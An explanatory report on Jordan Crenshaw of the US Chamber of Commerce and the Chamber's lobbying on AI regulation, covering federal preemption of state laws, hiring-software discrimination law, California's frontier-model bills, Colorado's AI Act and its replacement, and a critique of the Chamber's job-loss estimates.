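# Jordan Crenshaw and the US Chamber of Commerce on AI regulation

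## Who is Jordan Crenshaw, and whom does he speak for?

Jordan Crenshaw is an American lawyer and the senior vice president of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the technology policy arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber is a private association of businesses with no official standing in government. Crenshaw argues that existing law, voluntary standards and a few narrow new rules can handle most of the problems artificial intelligence raises, and that Congress should stop the states from passing broad AI laws. He calls the state laws a "patchwork", meaning that they differ from one another and a national business must follow them all.

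Crenshaw earned his undergraduate and law degrees at the College of William and Mary, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Jordan Crenshaw* profile. His early legal work was mostly in Virginia. He worked for the leadership of the Virginia Senate and in the state attorney general's office, and at the law firm McGuireWoods he worked on lawsuits over environmental nuisance and unwanted phone calls. He also worked at the US Department of Labor and the National Right to Work Defense Foundation, which litigates against compulsory union fees. At the Chamber he first led the Telecommunications and E-Commerce Policy Committee, whose subjects included broadband, cloud computing and federal privacy policy. He now runs C_TEC's policy team day to day and manages a privacy working group of nearly 300 companies and trade associations, which writes model privacy legislation.

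Before working on AI, Crenshaw worked on privacy, where business lobbyists were already asking Washington to replace state rules with a single federal one. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018 and other states followed with different ones, while bills for a national law stalled in Congress.

In an interview with TheBridge, a networking site for people in technology and politics, Crenshaw said that associations often have to "stand in the gap for innovators" who do not know their way around Washington. He added that innovators and their associations must tell policymakers how data and technology help public safety, lending and medicine, because officials rarely have time to learn the details. His statements are best read as advocacy for the Chamber's members.

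### The Chamber and its technology arm

The Chamber is 114 years old. In an event notice titled *Organized by U.S. Chamber of Commerce*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI called it the country's largest lobbying group and said it represents more than three million businesses and organizations. Its members range from small firms and local chambers of commerce to industry associations and large corporations.

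*The Interests of the Few*, Brown's report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, analyzes the Chamber's tax forms for 2021. The Chamber took in about $197 million in contributions that year, 97 percent of it from 1,308 contributors who gave $5,000 or more. Forty-six donors gave at least $1 million each, for a combined $93 million. The Chamber blacks out donors' names on the public copy of the form, as the law allows.

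In June 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced a $100 million contribution, larger than all 46 of those gifts combined, from one longtime member who asked for anonymity. The money cannot go to election activity or general operating costs. It supports a campaign called the New Fight for Free Enterprise. As part of that campaign, the Chamber wants a network of more than 1,500 state and local partners to spot policies it considers hostile to business and counter them before they spread to other states and to Washington. The announcement does not single out AI laws, but they are an obvious target.

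C_TEC is the part of the Chamber that deals with technology. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page, its purpose is to promote the role of technology in the economy and advocate policies that "drive economic growth, spur innovation, and create jobs." It writes letters to Congress, comments on proposed regulations, publishes reports and holds public events. Its AI working group, set up in 2019, had grown to more than 160 companies and associations by June 2023.

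Also in 2019, C_TEC and a sister department published ten AI principles written with more than 50 member companies. The principles contain nearly everything Crenshaw argues today. In *U.S. Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked governments to remember that existing law often covers decisions made with AI, to prefer rules for particular sectors, and to give high-risk uses more scrutiny than low-risk ones. It said new regulation should be "specific, narrowly tailored to appropriate use cases," and that governments should weigh it against the benefits that would be lost. The Chamber favored voluntary industry standards and opposed any requirement that companies hand over source code or algorithms. It also warned against "a patchwork of AI policies at the subnational level," five years before Colorado passed its broad AI law. The Chamber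 already held these positions, and used the word "patchwork," before Crenshaw became their main advocate. Tim Day, then C_TEC's senior vice president, presented the principles.

### How states and Congress share power over business

American states can regulate business without federal permission because each has a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Much of the law on contracts, insurance, employment and consumer protection rests on this power. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but one of them, the power over commerce among the states, covers nearly any product with a national market, so state and federal powers overlap.

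When state and federal laws conflict, the Constitution gives priority to valid federal law. Lawyers call it federal preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can expressly preempt state laws in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room. But federal law doesn't always displace state law. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a floor, and states may set a higher one. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether Congress should set a similar floor or a single national rule that no state may exceed.

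Preemption can also be temporary. A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing certain laws for a set number of years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would displace state laws on AI development for three years.

A president has much less room to override state AI laws alone. When President Trump issued an executive order against those laws in December 2025, Crenshaw praised it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), but added that Congress had to act to make a national policy permanent. The privacy group EPIC, which opposes preemption, goes further and contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*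 (2026).

### The AI Commission

The Chamber began its most ambitious work on AI in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, when it set up a Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation. Two former members of Congress led it, the Democrat John Delaney of Maryland and the Republican Mike Ferguson of New Jersey. Its aim, according to the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Launches Bipartisan Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Advance U.S. Leadership* (2022), was to bring together people from inside and outside industry and recommend durable policies that both parties could support.

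When the Commission reported, it had ten members besides its co-chairs. Five worked for companies (IBM, Salesforce, Bank of America, LinkedIn and the data firm LiveRamp), three for think tanks and two for universities. None came from a union or a civil rights organization. TechTarget's *New U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission to promote AI* quoted the analyst Kashyap Kompella, who expected the Commission to voice the views of the Chamber's stakeholders and thought the real question was whether self-regulation would be enough.

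The witnesses were a more varied group than the commissioners. The Commission heard from 87 people at five hearings in 2022, held in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington. Many came from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and General Motors, but in Palo Alto the Commission also heard from Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union, Doug Bloch of the Teamsters union and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI. Richards (2022), of C_TEC, reported that Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, opened that hearing by warning that systems able to work across many domains could cause "unanticipated and harmful outcomes." In Cleveland, doctors described gains in patient care as well as worries about bias and privacy, and workforce experts cautioned that AI was likely to displace many jobs.

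The Commission published its findings in March 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation Report and Recommendations* (2023) opened with a statement that few would have expected under the Chamber's name: "A failure to regulate AI will harm the economy," and might diminish individual rights as well. It then set out five "pillars" for regulation:

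- Efficiency: enforce the laws that already apply to AI, and write new ones only to fill gaps.
- Neutrality: regulate the uses and outcomes of AI, and leave the technology itself alone.
- Proportionality: where a gap exists, make the rules stricter as the risk rises.
- Collegiality: have federal agencies coordinate, with each contributing expertise on its own sector.
- Flexibility: encourage nonbinding standards and self-regulation, which can change faster than statutes.

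Beyond regulation, the Commission recommended more AI teaching in schools, retraining for workers, changes to the H-1B visa to admit more skilled immigrants, more resources for the patent office, and heavy investment in testing military AI systems.

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* described the report's call for rules as a departure from the lobby's "typical anti-regulatory stance," but also noted how much room the report left for exceptions. The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be ‘top priority’ for Congress* found the report short on specifics and took it as a sign that large companies wanted to help write any rules that came. The Hill's reading seems better. The urgency was new, but the Chamber had preferred existing law, sector rules and voluntary standards since 2019. A business that accepted all five pillars could still oppose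 almost any particular AI bill by arguing that current law already covered the harm or that the bill reached low-risk uses.

It is also unclear how far the report binds the Chamber. Its cover attributes the views only to the Commission. Yet David Hirschmann, then C_TEC's president, pledged in the foreword to work to get AI policies enacted, and C_TEC cited the report to Congress soon afterwards. In a June 2023 letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) to two senators, another C_TEC executive, Tom Quaadman, called it "imperative" for the federal government to lead in developing guardrails. The letter also promoted, especially for low-risk uses, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency's voluntary guidance on finding and reducing AI risks.

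Crenshaw's visible role was to speak for the project; he was neither a co-chair nor a commissioner. At the launch, when he was a vice president of C_TEC, he told TechTarget that the nation that led in AI would lead the century's economy and that China was a serious threat. He promoted the effort on local television in Tennessee the day before the first hearing (WBBJ-TV, *TN Organization Helps Push Use of AI Forward*, 2022). The day after the report came out, he presented its findings on an EqualAI podcast, *Can your company survive without AI adoption?*. It is unclear whether he helped draft the report.

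Crenshaw's summaries of the Commission's report were sometimes more optimistic than the report itself. In Inside South Florida's *How AI can impact the workforce*, a television segment that the Chamber paid for, he said the Commission had found AI "best positioned to fill gaps in the workforces, not replace it." The report says that investment in AI can both create and displace jobs, and Delaney spoke of "potential large scale job disruptions" in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI*.

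### Large donors and small businesses

The Chamber had more lobbyists working on federal AI policy in 2025 than any other organization. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a Public Citizen study of federal lobbying disclosures, counted 91 for the Chamber, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. An earlier Public Citizen report, *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, also ranked the Chamber first, with 81 lobbyists in 2023. The two counts do not establish a trend, because the later study added lobbying on data centers.

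The ranking counts every lobbyist who reported AI issues at least once in a year, and most of them work on other subjects too; the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2023 Annual Report* claims expertise in more than 300 policy areas. Ranking by spending gives a different order, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Federal disclosure forms do not break a client's spending down by issue, so it is hard to tell how much the Chamber spends on AI alone. Public Citizen is also a party to the dispute, since it campaigns for AI regulation and against broad preemption.

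Its deeper complaint is that the Chamber cites small businesses while working for large ones. Brown argues that organizations usually serve whoever pays for them, and that few small firms could afford the average itemized contribution of about $146,000. A handful of large gifts raise that average, but the 1,074 donors below it still gave about $31,000 each, a large sum for a restaurant or repair shop. Court records add some support. Public Citizen's *Empty Promises* examined 400 cases the Chamber took part in between 2018 and 2023, and found it backing Fortune 500 companies in 35 percent of them.

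A watchdog quoted in Common Dreams' *US Chamber of Commerce Is Big Business Masquerading as Mom and Pop* said the Chamber represents "the interests of Silicon Valley and Wall Street." The Chamber's tax forms show that it depends on large contributors, but the names are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell from the forms how many are technology companies. Some large payments may come from trade associations whose members are small.

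The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says it speaks for both large and small businesses. On its *Chamber on the Record* page, it says that "businesses of all sizes and sectors" rely on it and calls itself a big champion for small business. Its annual report describes large and small firms as parts of one ecosystem. Crenshaw applies the same reasoning to AI, using the Chamber's surveys of small businesses. In a statement for the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber, San Jose Chamber Host Representative Liccardo for Roundtable*, he said that six in ten small businesses in California were using AI and that they needed "regulatory certainty" to keep adopting it.

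This has some merit. A small shop that screens job applicants with AI software may dislike a state law on such software as much as the company that sells it does. But their interests can also differ. A safety rule that binds only the developers of the most powerful models would impose no direct duties on the shop.

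## What kind of AI regulation does he accept, and what does he oppose?

Crenshaw set out his position at length at two hearings in Washington. On September 29, 2022, he testified to a House Science subcommittee about managing the risks of AI. On January 31, 2023, he testified to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. Both hearings dealt mostly with software that scores, sorts or predicts, such as programs that rank job applicants.

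At the House hearing, Representative Jerry McNerney asked whether the Chamber would support an American AI law. Crenshaw replied that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation," according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). He made an exception for consumer privacy, where he wanted a single national standard. Otherwise he wanted NIST to finish its AI Risk Management Framework before anyone decided whether to regulate.

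Crenshaw accepts some binding rules. A federal privacy bill then before Congress would have banned the use of algorithms to discriminate against protected groups, and he said that most, if not all, of industry supported that ban, according to a transcript of the EEOC hearing *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023). He worried about the bill's impact assessments, which are studies a company must do of the harm its system might cause, and about how risky a system would have to be before a company had to do one. He also objected to a failed District of Columbia bill that could have imposed such assessments on small businesses and given individuals the right to sue over violations. In general, he is much more comfortable with laws that forbid a bad outcome than with laws that make companies show in advance that they have avoided it.

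### Existing law and hiring software

Crenshaw wrote in his statement to the EEOC, *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, that "AI is a tool that does not exist in a legal vacuum." For example, an employer that uses software to decide which applicants to interview is still bound by Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, color, sex, national origin or religion, and by the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protects disabled applicants.

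Title VII also covers unintentional bias. If a selection method screens out a protected group disproportionately, which lawyers call disparate impact, the employer must show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Federal guidelines offer a rough test, the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' pass rates. If the software advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the Black applicants' rate is 70 percent of the white applicants' rate, which is below four-fifths. That result calls for a closer look but does not prove a violation.

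The case that established disparate impact gives Crenshaw's argument some support. Moore (2023) described the case on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union in *Testimony Presented to the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. After Title VII passed, the Duke Power Company dropped its openly racist rules but began requiring two standardized tests for every job outside its lowest-paid department. The tests effectively blocked all Black workers from transferring. The workers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled the tests unlawful, applying an existing statute to a new screening device.

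But Duke Power's workers knew about the tests. Moore pointed out that people can challenge a discriminatory device only when they know it exists and can investigate it. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, or why, so they may have a claim under existing law but lack the information to bring it.

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, said at the EEOC hearing that courts developed discrimination law with human decision makers in mind, and that some of it fits software poorly. For example, a program might find that applicants likely to stay in a job for years make better employees, but screening for them could in effect exclude women of childbearing age, or people with disabilities who are more likely to take breaks from work. Kim wanted the agency to say that a statistical correlation alone cannot justify a hiring tool, that employers should look for less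 discriminatory alternatives, and that correcting a biased model is not itself discrimination.

Kim did not doubt that Title VII covers AI, and asked for guidance rather than a new statute. Crenshaw did not claim that current law was complete, either. In his House statement, he asked lawmakers to follow up on a federal study of existing AI rules and standards to find the gaps. His claim that the law already applies seems right, but it is a weaker argument against adding to the law, because an applicant who never learns about the software gets little help from it.

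Crenshaw opposed any federal mandate to reveal the full inner workings of hiring systems, arguing that applicants could game them and companies would lose intellectual property. He preferred that companies provide summaries. Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that an algorithm should be open to inspection and able to explain its output, so that applicants learn the reason for their scores. The two men disagree about inspection, but a company could give an applicant a reason without publishing its code.

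### Sector rules and voluntary standards

Where current law leaves a gap, Crenshaw wants separate rules for each sector, because a hiring program and a medical device can fail in different ways. Few of the other witnesses disagreed. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI helps businesses manage AI risks, told the House that oversight should be specific to the industry and the application. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's AI principles, asked the EEOC for guidance tailored to hiring.

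Hiring also shows a weakness of a purely sectoral approach. Moore described background checks that draw on criminal, eviction and credit records. These records contain many errors, and Black and Latino people are overrepresented in the damaging ones. A mistake in a landlord's court filing can therefore keep someone from getting a job, and a housing regulator and an employment regulator would each see only part of the problem. This is a reason for some common data rules beneath the sector rules. Crenshaw's support for a national privacy law suggests that he accepts common rules at least for data.

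Crenshaw favors voluntary standards mainly because, he argued, technology keeps changing while regulations stay fixed, and revisions are "often obsolete upon issuance." NIST's framework lets each industry develop its own profile, a plan for reducing risk that fits its goals and legal duties. He also noted that more than two dozen developers of self-driving cars had sent voluntary safety self-assessments to the federal road safety agency. That is good evidence that companies will publish something when asked, but not that the documents were candid or that the cars became safer.

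Representative Don Beyer asked at the House hearing whether it was naive to think standards could stay voluntary indefinitely. The witness from NIST replied that companies would adopt the framework if they found it valuable. Crenshaw gave a better answer a few minutes later. He said that if a company claims to follow a guideline and does not, "there is some teeth there," because agencies can act against it. But this applies only to companies that claim to follow one.

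Isbell said that protections spread through industry when the market or public policy requires them. Singh reported that companies trying to regulate themselves did not know "what does good look like." Many were also reluctant to share reports on their AI systems widely because they could not tell how they compared with competitors. Singh wanted government standards that could make disclosure mandatory. Her company stood to gain from such a mandate, but the problem she described is plausible, because the first company to publish its flaws takes a risk that competitors avoid by staying silent.

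### Does fear of lawsuits make companies careful?

Crenshaw told the EEOC that companies are "very risk-averse" about legal liability and that the market also gives them a reason to address the risks of AI. If he is right, the threat of a discrimination suit should lead the makers of hiring software to test it thoroughly.

Other witnesses at the EEOC hearing described something close to the opposite. Venkatasubramanian, who had worked with a vendor of such software, said that vendors run only the tests that official guidelines call for. He said managers discourage developers from testing further because the results might reveal a problem that someone could later use against the vendor. Manish Raghavan, an MIT computer scientist who had interviewed many developers, had seen the same thing. For example, the American Psychological Association recommends checking whether a tool predicts job performance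 better for some groups than for others, which is called differential validity, but vendors often don't check because the federal guidelines do not explicitly mention it.

Commissioner Andrea Lucas, who had opened by stressing how much protection existing civil rights law already provides, gave a similar account. She recalled that when she was in private practice, clients sometimes hesitated to analyze their own hiring for disparate impact because they feared that knowing the result would leave them worse off.

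These accounts come from experience, not a survey, and no software vendor testified, as Commissioner Keith Sonderling complained. But the people giving them agree despite their different views of regulation. Raghavan also said in liability's favor that the four-fifths rule pushes vendors to look for models that are just as accurate but have smaller gaps between groups. So fear of a lawsuit seems to change what companies do, but mostly where the government has named a specific test. Without such a test, that fear can discourage companies from checking for gaps.

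### Audits and the human baseline

Crenshaw discouraged making outside audits compulsory until standards and best practices exist, though such audits might find problems a vendor would rather not know about. He wrote that no one certifies AI auditors, so nothing guarantees that their methods are valid or reliable. This is a serious objection, since a bad audit could wrongly clear a biased product. Raghavan's testimony offers it some support. Developers test a model on past data before releasing it, and a model that passes can still produce large disparities when the real applicants differ from those in the data.

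The argument that standards are missing is weaker for hiring, though. Nancy Tippins, an industrial psychologist, told the EEOC that the profession already has standards for validating employment tests and that they apply to AI-based ones. These include a recommendation that employers audit their selection systems for equal treatment of applicants. Venkatasubramanian suggested using several measures of disparity together, since each captures something different. Moore asked for independent audits. The field lacked an agreed way to certify auditors, which is a narrower problem than Crenshaw suggested. He also gave the commission no way to tell when standards would be good enough, so the delay he favored could last a long time.

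Crenshaw's most distinctive argument is that regulators should compare an AI system's results with those of a person doing the same work, not with "vague AI-related risks without meaningful context." He calls this the "human-baseline approach." People are often bad at hiring. Moore cited a 2022 study that sent more than 80,000 fictitious applications to large American employers and found that applicants with traditionally Black names were less likely to advance than otherwise similar applicants with traditionally white ones. If a program discriminates less than the managers it replaces, banning it for being imperfect would leave applicants worse off.

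Few people have compared AI hiring with human hiring, however, and Moore told the commission that there was a dearth of controlled testing. One study that did compare them, a 2022 white paper from the research group Learning Collider, found that a standard AI tool selected 50 percent fewer Black applicants than human screeners did. A single white paper cannot settle how hiring software performs in general, but this one shows that the software can compare badly with human screeners.

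The approach also fits badly with Crenshaw's caution about audits. To learn whether a program beats the human baseline, someone must record how applicants from each group fare under both methods and compare the results, which is much of what an audit does. The baseline is a sensible way to decide whether to use AI at all, but it is less helpful for choosing between programs. Raghavan said that models of very similar accuracy can differ dramatically in how many people they select from each group. An employer could therefore choose a model that improves on its managers' decisions but still discriminates more than necessary.

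### Federal action under Biden

Crenshaw's complaints about the Biden administration were largely about procedure. In October 2022 the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five nonbinding principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. Crenshaw favors voluntary standards, but he said policymakers should view the Blueprint more skeptically than NIST's work. NIST had held three workshops and repeatedly invited written comments, while the only formal request for information behind the Blueprint had been about biometrics, such as face recognition. Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, told the EEOC that a lot of consultation had gone into it.

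Crenshaw was also concerned about the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022, the agency asked whether it should write rules on automated decisions for the whole economy. In his written statement to the House, *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw* (2022), he said the FTC should first let NIST finish its framework and let Congress "speak clearly" about AI policy. NIST published the framework in January 2023. Congress passed no general AI law, and the FTC had not produced such a rule by the time Biden left office.

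He also told the EEOC that agencies needed a thorough public record if they wanted courts to keep deferring to their readings of the law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, which made it riskier for agencies to interpret old statutes broadly to cover new technology. That makes it harder to rely on existing law to deal with AI.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST more work on standards and testing, the kind of work Crenshaw had praised. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. By the criteria in his earlier testimony, this was the kind of mandate he had warned about, because it was imposed without a new law from Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

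### Frontier models: SB 1047 and SB 53

Unlike rules on hiring software, California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was about "critical harms," such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. It covered frontier models that cost more than $100 million to train and used computing power above a set threshold. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors each year, and report safety incidents to the state. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

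The Chamber opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter of August 22, 2024, calling the bill premature and duplicative. Supporters, including the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought it required little of developers. Leading developers had already promised to test their models for severe dangers, and the bill would have made that testing mandatory.

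Crenshaw's arguments about hiring apply only partly to this case. His point about audits is probably stronger here, because hiring tests have decades of professional standards behind them, while tests for catastrophic risk had very few standards. His point about existing law is weaker, because no equivalent of Title VII specified which dangers a developer should look for before releasing a model. Ordinary liability law works mainly after an injury, and the damages from a mass-casualty attack could exceed what any company could pay. The human baseline has to be adapted somewhat, because the model is not replacing an employee. The closest equivalent is to compare what a malicious person could do with the model and without it. SB 1047 partly did this by excluding harms from information already reasonably available to the public.

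Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The Chamber prefers regulating uses over technology for similar reasons. But Newsom was open to state regulation, and a year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability.

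SB 53 is closer to what Crenshaw described to the House in 2022, when he said that agencies could punish a company for claiming to follow a guideline and then ignoring it. Under SB 53, however, a large developer can't avoid that risk by making no such claim. SB 53 is also part of the patchwork of state laws that he wants Congress to prevent.

Crenshaw said little about catastrophic risk at either hearing. Representative Brad Sherman asked the House witnesses whether anyone was working to keep AI from developing general intelligence, self-awareness or a survival instinct. Isbell and the NIST witness answered, but Crenshaw did not. In his opening remarks, he had said the danger was AI "in the wrong hands like those of our adversaries." His written statements for both hearings quote a Teamsters official who had come to think that talk of a "robot apocalypse" was mostly hyperbole, and that supervision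 by algorithms was the bigger threat to workers. The testimony predates the AI incidents of 2026, so it doesn't show whether they have changed his mind.

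## How costly is a patchwork of state AI laws?

Crenshaw's case against broad state AI laws is mainly economic. In November 2025, he and Michael Richards, a former C_TEC colleague, argued that a company selling in every state must in effect follow the most restrictive state's law, wherever it is based (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). They said small firms can least afford to comply and will therefore use less AI and fall behind larger competitors. Crenshaw and Richards called this an "interstate innovation tax" and gave the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines.

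Part of this argument is clearly right. Reading a statute and hiring a lawyer cost about as much for a firm of ten people as for a much larger one, so they take a bigger share of the small firm's revenue. The claim that the strictest state's law ends up governing everyone is less certain. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who says that state privacy laws follow different models, so a business may have to pay to comply with each one. If the strictest law governed everyone, companies would have only one set of rules to follow, and the complaint would be that those rules were too strict, not that they differed between states.

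Crenshaw and Richards also pointed to the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Most bills never become law, and many of these would not have regulated private business. The largest group in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, with 223 bills, dealt with public-sector governance.

### Colorado's law

Crenshaw's main cost figures are based on the Colorado AI Act (SB 205), which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems.

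Developers had to tell deployers what a system was for, what kinds of data they had trained it on, how they had tested it for bias and where it might fail. Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy, assess the system's impact every year, tell people when they were using AI, explain unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal to a human. A deployer that found its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The state could seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2024), but the Act created no private right of action, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted.

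The coffee shop is a poor example of a business that would have had these duties. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) sorted 31 uses of AI by whether the Act would cover them. It listed screening résumés and reviewing rental applications as covered, but not timing marketing emails, suggesting products or filtering spam. The Act also exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk policy and the yearly assessments. The Chamber's showcase for small business AI is a San Francisco coffee roaster whose owner uses it for product descriptions and marketing emails. The Act would not have covered those uses, though a shop that used AI to screen job applicants would still have had to tell them.

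On May 7, 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Polis a letter asking him to veto the bill. Richards, who signed the letter, wrote that legislators had rushed the bill through without working out where existing law fell short, and that it could keep small businesses from using AI. Polis signed the bill ten days later. Legislators then delayed the law's start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026.

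The Act never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general had also said he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared a replacement (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). Legislators introduced the replacement bill, SB 189, on May 1 and passed it by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first one "was pretty aggressive."

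The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. From January 1, 2027, developers must still give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. xAI's lawsuit could delay the law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

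A company that tried to prepare early therefore had to plan for three starting dates and two sets of duties. The extra planning cost money, probably a lot for firms without a legal department, but it was caused by repeated changes within one state.

### Where the job figures come from

Crenshaw and Richards cited a projection that the Colorado AI Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. It comes from the report by Young and colleagues, which the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise," published that August. They used a commercial model from the company REMI, which estimates how a change in costs, investment or productivity spreads through prices, hiring and trade. The user has to supply the initial change, and the results depend heavily on it:

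| Assumed effect of the Act | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital deals fall 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Money raised per deal falls 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Spending on personnel technology rises 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Tech sector's contribution to growth falls 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise 1% in six sectors | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

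Crenshaw and Richards used the largest job figure, which assumes that the Act would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Young and colleagues did not base that percentage on any company's compliance bills. They wrote that data were limited and that they wanted to show how much harm "even a minimal cost burden" could do. But 1 percent of a hospital's total costs, including nurses' pay and the building, is a lot to spend on complying with one AI law. Young and colleagues did try to estimate the direct cost for personnel departments, and arrived at no more than $99.4 million a year statewide and about one twenty-seventh as many lost jobs.

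The $7 billion also sounds worse than the GDP figure for the same scenario because it measures output, which includes sales between businesses and so counts some value more than once.

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026), a separate state organization, cites the other large scenario in a column, with 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion at risk. It also says that the Act's passage helped set off a "tech-exodus." This is possible, since a law can drive companies away before it takes effect, but showing it would require comparing Colorado with similar states that passed no such law.

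The Chamber then used REMI's model to extend the Colorado estimates to the whole country, and got two results. In the first, small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17 percent and the country loses 92,000 jobs. The Colorado study used 17 percent, so somebody at the Chamber may have mistaken the decimal 0.17 for a percentage. The 17 percent figure was itself a measure of the drop in European venture capital deals after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and few small businesses such as coffee shops raise venture capital. Even with the right percentage, the total is hard to reproduce. Colorado loses 328 jobs in the 17 percent scenario and has about 2 percent of the country's jobs, so simple scaling gives a national loss of fewer than 20,000.

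The second result is a loss for the United States of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030, from a 1 percent decline in productivity. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects" this decline for Colorado, but Young and colleagues, who wrote the institute's paper, used it as an illustration and said that it rested solely on an assumption. They took the number from *The $38 Billion Mistake* (Longe 2025), a policy brief about Florida for the James Madison Institute, a think tank in that state. Longe wrote, "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient."

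The GDP loss is also small relative to the economy. US GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so $53.7 billion is less than 0.2 percent of it. Longe's model, which also assumed that individual workers would become less productive, gave a loss of $38 billion a year for Florida alone, nearly 2 percent of the state's economy. As a share of the economy, that is about ten times the Chamber's estimate. One possible reason is that firms in REMI's model at first respond to lower productivity by hiring more people to maintain output. The two models had similar starting points but produced very different results, so neither result deserves much confidence.

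In his policy priorities for 2026, Crenshaw wrote that state laws "could cost the economy over $50 billion in GDP and a quarter million jobs." The GDP figure roughly matches the previous one, but the job figure is about a third of the earlier 713,000, and he did not explain the difference.

All these estimates cover costs almost exclusively. Young and colleagues acknowledged that they generally left out effects on consumers, such as the benefit to someone who gets a job or loan that a biased program would have denied.

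### One strict law or fifty different ones?

Even with better inputs, the national estimate would not measure the cost of a patchwork. The Chamber modeled Colorado's requirements in all 50 states, which amounts to a single strict law for the whole country. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal copy of the Colorado AI Act, the patchwork would be gone, but the estimated losses would be the same.

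An economist measuring the cost of a patchwork would have to compare one national law with many state laws that protect people just as well but in different ways. The difference in cost would come from things like extra legal research, duplicate paperwork and separate versions of a product. None of the figures from the Chamber or the Common Sense Institute isolates that difference.

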